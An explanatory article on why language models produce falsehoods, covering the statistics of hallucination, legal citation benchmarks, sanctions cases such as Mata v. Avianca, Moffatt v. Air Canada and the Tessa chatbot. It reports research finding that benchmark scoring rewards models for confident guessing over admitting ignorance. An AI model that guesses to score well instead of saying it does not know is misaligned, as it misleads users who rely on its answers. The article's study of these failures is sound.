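# Harms from unreliable generative AI: invented legal citations and chatbot errors

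## Why language models state falsehoods, and how often

A language model is a program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Most of their answers are sound, but some are false, and these read just like the rest. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York penalised lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answer about fares. In 2023, an American eating-disorder organisation withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, which had given users weight-loss advice.

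Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Some companies that sell legal software have used the term only for court cases that do not exist, while most researchers also count a real case that the model describes wrongly. The choice of definition can greatly change the reported error rate.

### Why a court citation is easy to imitate

When a user asks for a case that supports a point of law, a model working from memory looks nothing up. It builds the answer piece by piece, each time choosing among the continuations that its training has made probable. An American case citation suits this process well, because its form hardly varies: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, the court and the year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example "In re Grand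 Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)". Every part of it is well formed. Volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series exists and so does page 348, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A language model learns the form of a legal citation thoroughly because it recurs in countless documents. It learns which name goes with which number less reliably, because courts and commentators cite a few landmark decisions constantly and most decisions rarely. When a case appears only once or twice in the training data, the model has little to recall but can still produce a citation in the correct format.

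### The statistical argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which developers fit it to a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that the resulting base model will produce errors even if every statement in that text is true.

They compare two tasks. One is to write a valid statement. The other, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid or an error. The test for this second task mixes valid statements from the training distribution half and half with errors picked at random. Any base model can sit the test, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement: label as valid whatever receives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label the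 rest as errors. Writing valid text turns out to be at least as hard as this kind of judging, in the following sense:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that a statement from the base model is an error. The term err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies when used to judge whether they are valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones. Poor calibration is measured by δ, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it rates above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same statements.

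The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of those errors. If the judge rejects some valid statements, the training distribution puts at least their combined probability below the threshold, and the model puts the same amount there, to within δ. Valid statements can hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest lies on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, and the factor of 2 comes from undoing the half-and-half mix.

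Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and nothing else about a person predicts the date. If the training text lacks the birthday, the judge can do little better than guess at random, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

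A model with a large δ could avoid these errors, but ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text, and whenever δ is not near zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve the match.

For facts without any pattern, a sharper theorem implies that a base model should err on at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. The theorem draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that turn up exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong, minus some corrections. The main correction, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so it hardly matters with a large corpus.

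The page number in a case citation, like a person's birthday, cannot be worked out from the parties' names. But volume numbers rise over the years and the court usually determines the reporter series, so a model can get part of a citation right without having seen it.

Falsehoods are not inevitable in a finished product, because the bound applies to base models with small δ, and a chatbot can also look things up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text.

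Missing knowledge is also only part of the cause. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. For many of the errors, the same model gave the deciding fact correctly when asked for it alone. Hu and colleagues attribute this to strong associations in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, which can outweigh what the question states.

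### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully and, they hope, truthfully. In this stage, called post-training, they could teach the model to abstain, or say that it does not know, instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to teach this to the tests developers use to compare their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used this kind of scoring, and the tenth gave at best partial credit for admitting ignorance.

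Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The same 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and a model scores better by abstaining unless its chance of being right exceeds 75%. School exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same principle.

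The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues support it only with a proof and a survey of tests. They did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much less it hallucinated, so it is still unclear how much of the problem grading explains.

In law, models clearly do give answers when they should abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each citing a case whose holding, the point of law it decided, the model had to pick from a list. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative models, most of them small, inexpensive 2026 releases running with little or no reasoning, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked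 wrongly in only 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items where the right holding was listed, compared with under 8% for every generative model. A company selling a chatbot to the public might not accept that tradeoff, but a lawyer probably would, since an unnecessary abstention means one more search and a wrong authority may end up before a judge.

### Early measurements, and the limits of retrieval

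Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in law, in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to four models of the time, asking for instance which judge wrote the opinion or whether the court had affirmed the decision below. On questions with a checkable answer, error rates ranged from 58% for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The pattern of errors fits the statistical argument. Errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for cases from the district courts, the lowest level. In three of the four models, they also fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

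Questioning a model may not reveal its errors. The models tended to answer yes when asked whether a case existed, regardless of which case it was, and the confidence stated in all four models' answers was higher than their accuracy justified.

Software companies responded with retrieval, in which the system searches a database for texts that resemble the question and passes them to the model with it, so that the model does not answer from memory alone. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American suppliers of legal research, built such tools, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products on just over 200 legal questions that they had registered in advance. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support the answer, on 17% to 33% of the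 questions. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse.

Retrieval can fail in both the search step and the writing step. The search selects documents largely by similarity of wording, but a legal text's authority depends on the court, the date and whether a later decision has overruled it. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, LexisNexis's tool produced a real case by a different judge, apparently because a party in it had the surname Luther. The writing can be wrong even when the search finds the right document. Westlaw's tool, a Thomson Reuters product, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had decided. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing when the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

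Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright invention. A reader can expose an invented case in a minute by searching for its name, but has to open and read a real case to find that it does not support the claim.

### Newer models

The models in those two studies are long out of date, and many people expected the problem to fade in newer ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 of late 2025. They gave each model the same 92 requests to draft legal documents, modelled on filings in which courts had found invented citations. They then checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference number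 belonged to different cases.

GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The best model of mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the difference from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The models averaged roughly a thousand citations each, so the lowest rate reflects only about a dozen invented cases and is not precise to two decimal places. The cause of the rise is less clear. Newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did and choose less famous ones, which makes each citation harder to recall and check. But this doesn't fully explain the rise, because GPT-4o also cited obscure cases and had the lowest rate.

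These figures are far below those of Dahl and colleagues, partly because the task is different. Dahl and colleagues asked about cases they had picked at random. In a drafting task, the model picks the case, and it tends to pick cases that its training text mentions often.

Results for Thai law are much more favourable. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, some only weeks old in November 2026, on 500 sets of questions from decided Thai cases and checked whether the statute sections they cited existed. Working from memory alone, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, its successor Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The weakest open model, a small one from Nvidia, invented 53%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none. Some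 of the small open models never called the tool and continued to invent sections.

The figures of 6.57% and 0 in 6,157 come from different models and concern different kinds of legal authority, so they don't show that the problem disappeared within a year. A legal code numbers its sections in order, so a guess within the range will usually match a real section, and other texts cite the important sections repeatedly. Case law offers neither advantage. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) allows a comparison of the two within the same answers. A law graduate checked every reference in 189 examination answers by three older models, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that 66.9% of 441 references to precedents were false, against 14.8% of 2,575 references to statutes. One person did the checking, and the count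 includes misquotations, but the gap is large enough to remain even if other checkers disagreed with a fair number of the judgements. When the researchers supplied the relevant statutes in the prompt, the share of false references fell for every model.

Counting only citations to nonexistent sources as hallucinations also misses many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a provision that does not exist, but 45.2% referred to a real provision that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right, and the worst got 23.1% right. An automated grader produced these figures, and three legal experts who checked a subset agreed with it on 91% of answers. Liu and colleagues also used the narrow definition, and they describe their own rates as a lower bound for that reason.

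Even the narrow count depends on the list used to check the citations. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the statute citations in 400 answers about Ukrainian law against a database compiled from court decisions. With an early, sparse version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations were counted as invented. With a much fuller version ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%, and the ranking of the four models changed. All 54 provisions that were marked as missing from the sparse database were real. Liu and colleagues' count is less exposed to this problem because they checked against Westlaw, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out any citation they could not confirm or rule out using their collection of statutes.

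### From a rate to a brief

A brief that cites many cases is more likely to contain an invented one than the rate per citation suggests. If each of 20 citations has the same probability r of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − r)^20. That chance is about 22% at a rate of 1.23% and about 74% at 6.57%.

Real errors cluster, rather than occurring independently, where the law is obscure or where the user wants support for a point that no court has accepted. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain an invented case than the calculation suggests, but those that do are likely to contain several. The brief in *Mata* contained six. A lawyer who finds one invented case therefore has reason to distrust every other citation in the brief.

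## Invented citations in court filings

### The checks that failed in *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata*, a lawyer searched for one of the cases ChatGPT had given him, could not find it, and relied on it anyway. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out the full sequence of events in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before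 and assumed was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", asked for specific holdings, and added "show me more cases". He never asked whether any court had rejected the argument. ChatGPT produced names, citations and excerpts, but no complete opinion.

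Schwartz confirmed two of the cases through his research service. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 federal appeals court decision, but did not find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the brief was filed or some weeks later. Castel noted that in either case, Schwartz made a submission after the search and did not disclose that he had failed to find the case. Schwartz said he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to access.

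Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, under penalty of perjury, and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but had not read any of the authorities it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers did check the cases, and on 15 March they told the court that they could not locate most of them, listing seven. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the brief. The court ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On 25 April he filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with eight attached, though the fake ones were only excerpts. Schwartz did not admit where they came from until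 25 May, after the court had ordered LoDuca to explain why it should not punish him. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the six fake opinions.

A careful reader would have doubted the *Varghese* excerpt. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The excerpt begins as Susan Varghese's suit over the death of George Varghese, then becomes Anish Varghese's claim against an airline that refused him a seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish files for one kind of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, is in another. The text breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number belongs to a different case, and the law-report page given for it falls within another court's decision. It also cites other cases that do not exist, and cites real ones for points that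 do not appear in them.

Castel attached the fake opinion to his own as an appendix, and the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first included its full text. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), they also added links from its citations to other fake cases, but removed the text within a few days.

### What the judge punished, and who was harmed

Under the law that Castel applied, an American federal court that raises sanctions on its own initiative, as he did, must find that the lawyers acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. If Avianca had asked for sanctions instead, unreasonable conduct would have been enough, but the lawyers would first have had 21 days to withdraw the brief.

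Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' conscious avoidance and in their lies. Conscious avoidance means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and knew that the court had not found it either. LoDuca had sworn to statements without checking them. LoDuca also lied to get more time, saying that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz falsely said that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, when it had supplied all of his substantive arguments. Castel wrote that if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's warning or the April orders, the record "would look quite different".

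He also described the harm that fake opinions cause. The opposing party spends time and money exposing them, and the court loses time for other work. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Fake opinions also harm the judges whose names appear on them and the parties to whom they attribute fictional conduct. The public may grow cynical about lawyers and courts, and a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. The $5,000 went to the court, and Avianca, which had not asked for its legal costs, received nothing.

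### Counting the cases

The standard record of later incidents is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in the spring of 2025. It held 160 cases at the start of July 2025 and 912 in late January 2026. On 12 October 2026 Vaquill, which sells legal data, found 2,184 cases there, 1,492 of them American; the page was marked as last updated on 10 October. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

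Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use remained an allegation, which he describes as a judgement call. The count is of decisions rather than errors or penalties, so an entry may concern one invented case or many, and it may record only a warning. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

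Sometimes it is unclear whether AI invented a citation. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief, and the court did not determine their origin. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a separate, commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

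A rising count may mean that more people are using AI, that more judges and opponents are checking, or that Charlotin is finding more of the decisions. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described the 719 cases then on record as tiny compared with the volume of American litigation, but warned that courts may miss others.

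The number of cases per quarter has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of this drop is probably an artefact, because Charlotin adds older decisions to the database as he finds them. In late January the database had 912 entries, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 were from before 2026. Subtracting Robert's four quarterly figures from the November total leaves 944 from before 2026. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

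Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". If he is right, Liu and colleagues were too pessimistic in predicting that the trend would not correct itself as models improved. Fear of sanctions could also have made lawyers check citations more carefully, and a count of decisions does not show how much each factor contributed.

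### Who files them

By Vaquill's count, self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587. Courts tend to treat self-represented litigants mildly. Of Charlotin's 50 entries for 9 to 23 January 2026, 28 involve people representing themselves. Sixteen of them received a warning, three had to pay money, and one faced a recommendation that the court dismiss the case.

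The lawyers mostly come from small practices. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyer acted for the plaintiff in 56% of cases and for the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

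These figures do not show that small firms are more careless. Small and solo practices dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and she had no count of the filings that firms of each size make. But small firms face pressures that make the mistake easier, including heavy caseloads and little support staff. In *Mata*, the firm also lacked a subscription that covered federal law well. Large firms have more resources, but they make the mistake too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a federal judge for a filing with invented citations, according to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*.

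### Later cases

Some filings have contained invented facts as well as invented law. Stephen Aarons, who was appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief then described police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Finding this error required comparing the brief with the trial record, because a search of case law would not have exposed it.

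Tools built for lawyers have not prevented such failures. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man challenging his prison sentence. Howe had a staff member draft the briefs with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and did not properly check the result. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, the opening brief misquoted real decisions and misstated what they had held. The judges became suspicious partly because the brief's file name began with "CoCounsel Skills", Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reported. The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and ordered the appointment of a new lawyer. The case then needed new briefs and the client had to wait longer, a harm the judges acknowledged in a passage quoted by the legal blog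 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

A filer may cite an invented case without setting out to use a chatbot. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to its report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

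Opponents and judges can miss invented citations too, though both caught them in *Mata*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for a brief with invented citations, but denied the other side its legal fees because that side should have caught them, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. In Georgia, a trial judge sided with a party whose citations were apparently fake, and an appeals court vacated the order in June 2025. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) described it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind.

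### Sanctions and filing rules

Financial penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American entries that involve a lawyer and give a dollar figure, although one Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, reached about $110,000. These sums include awards of legal costs as well as fines. Some courts have also imposed non-financial penalties. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges added that the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers' first attempt at a correction had included disclosure and an apology, much as Castel had said three years earlier.

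Some lawyers keep citing fake cases after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. The state's Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026. In New York's *LeTennier* case, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after he had been alerted to the problem, and then told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges were unimpressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations.

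Courts have also begun to change their filing rules. Florida's new rule requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This wording covers any false citation, whether a person or AI wrote it, so a court applying it would not have to settle the question that the Nebraska judges left open. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule aimed at AI itself, which would have required a certificate about AI use, but decided against it, according to Vaquill.

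Another signature may add little. A lawyer who signs a federal brief already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. LoDuca even signed under penalty of perjury. A rule that mentions citations may remind a busy lawyer to look them up, but Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and still file a tainted brief.

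### Whether software can do the checking

A program could check every citation before filing, and Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short passages to measure how well current models do this. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The errors include nonexistent cases, names that do not match the citation, wrong page references, altered quotations and misstated holdings.

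They then gave several models a set of search tools and up to 30 steps to check each passage. OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it flagged that share of the errors in the test passages. Recall ignores false alarms, which precision measures: the share of flagged items that really are errors. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%. Its recall was 84.4%, and Liu and colleagues report a precision of 40.8%. For every 100 real errors, the system finds about 84 and also raises about 123 false alarms.

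Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent running the Opus 4.8 model, missed more errors than the GPT-5 system but raised fewer false alarms. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, so for the same 100 errors it would find about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the test, but a lawyer checking a brief before filing might still prefer the GPT-5 system, since checking a false alarm takes minutes and missing a fake case can lead to a sanction. False alarms matter more for a court screening thousands of filings. They would also make up a larger share of the flags there, because errors are rarer in real filings than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain one.

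The systems were best at detecting the kind of error that the lawyers made in *Mata*. With the search tools, all but the smallest model found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. The page numbers of many decisions are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

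Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and often found other evidence for the rest. Long filings are also harder to check. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of passages, although the typical passage contained only two citations, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

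Checking whether a case exists can be free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing AI's work with court records, offered by the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. A fuller check is harder for someone without a subscription. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' records system charges by the page and that commercial services can bill up to $100 for a single query. They contrast this with Canada, where one free database, CanLII, covers courts across the country and a tribunal has said that checking a citation takes only "a simple search".

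## Wrong answers from an organisation's own chatbot

In *Mata*, the lawyers chose to use ChatGPT and had a professional duty to check its output. A customer who types a question into a company's website has not chosen the software and often cannot tell how it works. The deployer, the organisation that provides the system to users, chooses it and can test it first.

A rule-based chatbot picks its replies from a set that people wrote in advance, for instance by looking for keywords in the user's message. A generative chatbot composes new replies with a language model. According to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), the developers of a rule-based chatbot control every reply but cannot foresee every message, while a generative chatbot converses more freely but needs far more data and expertise to build. A reviewer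 can read all of a rule-based chatbot's replies before release, but not everything that a generative chatbot might write. If a prepared reply does contain a mistake, it reaches everyone who triggers that reply until somebody edits the text.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel at once, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the reply quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another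 page of the site, whose policy excluded requests made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and the return on 16 November, both at the ordinary price, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, a day before the return flight. The tribunal did not consider whether the return ticket might have qualified under the airline's actual policy. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

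Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as negligent misrepresentation: a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies and loses by it. He found all five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
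2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own bereavement page.
3. **Negligence.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. **Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

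The finding of negligence has the least support. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, regretted in McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have explained how it built and tested the chatbot and argued that it had not been careless, even though the reply was wrong, but it offered no such evidence.

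Instead, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity argument is his reading of a defence that the airline had barely developed, though many later accounts attribute it directly to Air Canada. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared in a fixed page or a chat.

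Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not shown why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

To calculate the damages, Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. He accepted $380 as the basic fare each way, because Air Canada was best placed to give the true figure and had given none. He then added the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt's own calculation had left out:

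$1,630.36 paid − $979.48 owed = $650.88

The airline had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The tribunal made a $10 addition error in each of two totals, the original ticket price and the reduced price. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, for a total of $1,640.36, and the components of the reduced price add up to $969.48. Based on the tribunal's own figures, the award should have been $20 higher.

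The decision is a weak legal authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal that worked from written submissions, and it sets no precedent, as the Canadian Press noted in CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*. An employee represented the airline. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among law academics, notes that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, which could explain the thin arguments. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant part. The decision therefore leaves open whether a suitable contract term would have protected the airline.

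### What kind of chatbot Air Canada had

Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models existed before ChatGPT, but few companies had offered one to customers by then. Commentators still often present the case as an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, discusses it under a heading about hallucinations and calls the policy "fabricated".

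The other evidence is second-hand. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that an airline spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. Ars Technica reported that Air Canada's chief information officer had described it in March 2023 as an AI "experiment". Both statements can be true, because companies also use "AI" for older software that matches a question to a prepared reply. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the fault may have been an inaccurate or outdated script. That seems more likely than a hallucination, because the reply contained a working link and the name of a real form, and the spokesperson's account, if correct, rules out a generative model.

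The technology did not affect Rivers's ruling on responsibility, but it could affect how another court rules on reliance. Sookman told National Magazine that customers who know AI can be unreliable might find it harder to prove that they reasonably trusted its advice.

### Tessa as its builders tested it

The history of Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, is much better documented. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues already had an online prevention programme called Student Bodies. It worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach many people. With funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, the team rewrote the material as an introduction and eight scripted conversations, which Tessa delivered on the platform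 of X2AI (later renamed Cass).

Some of the scripted replies were inappropriate at first, even though experts had written them. When Tessa asked for a small goal for healthy eating, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa's prepared reply congratulated her on her hard work. Another user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The researchers replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording and wrote separate replies for users who responded negatively.

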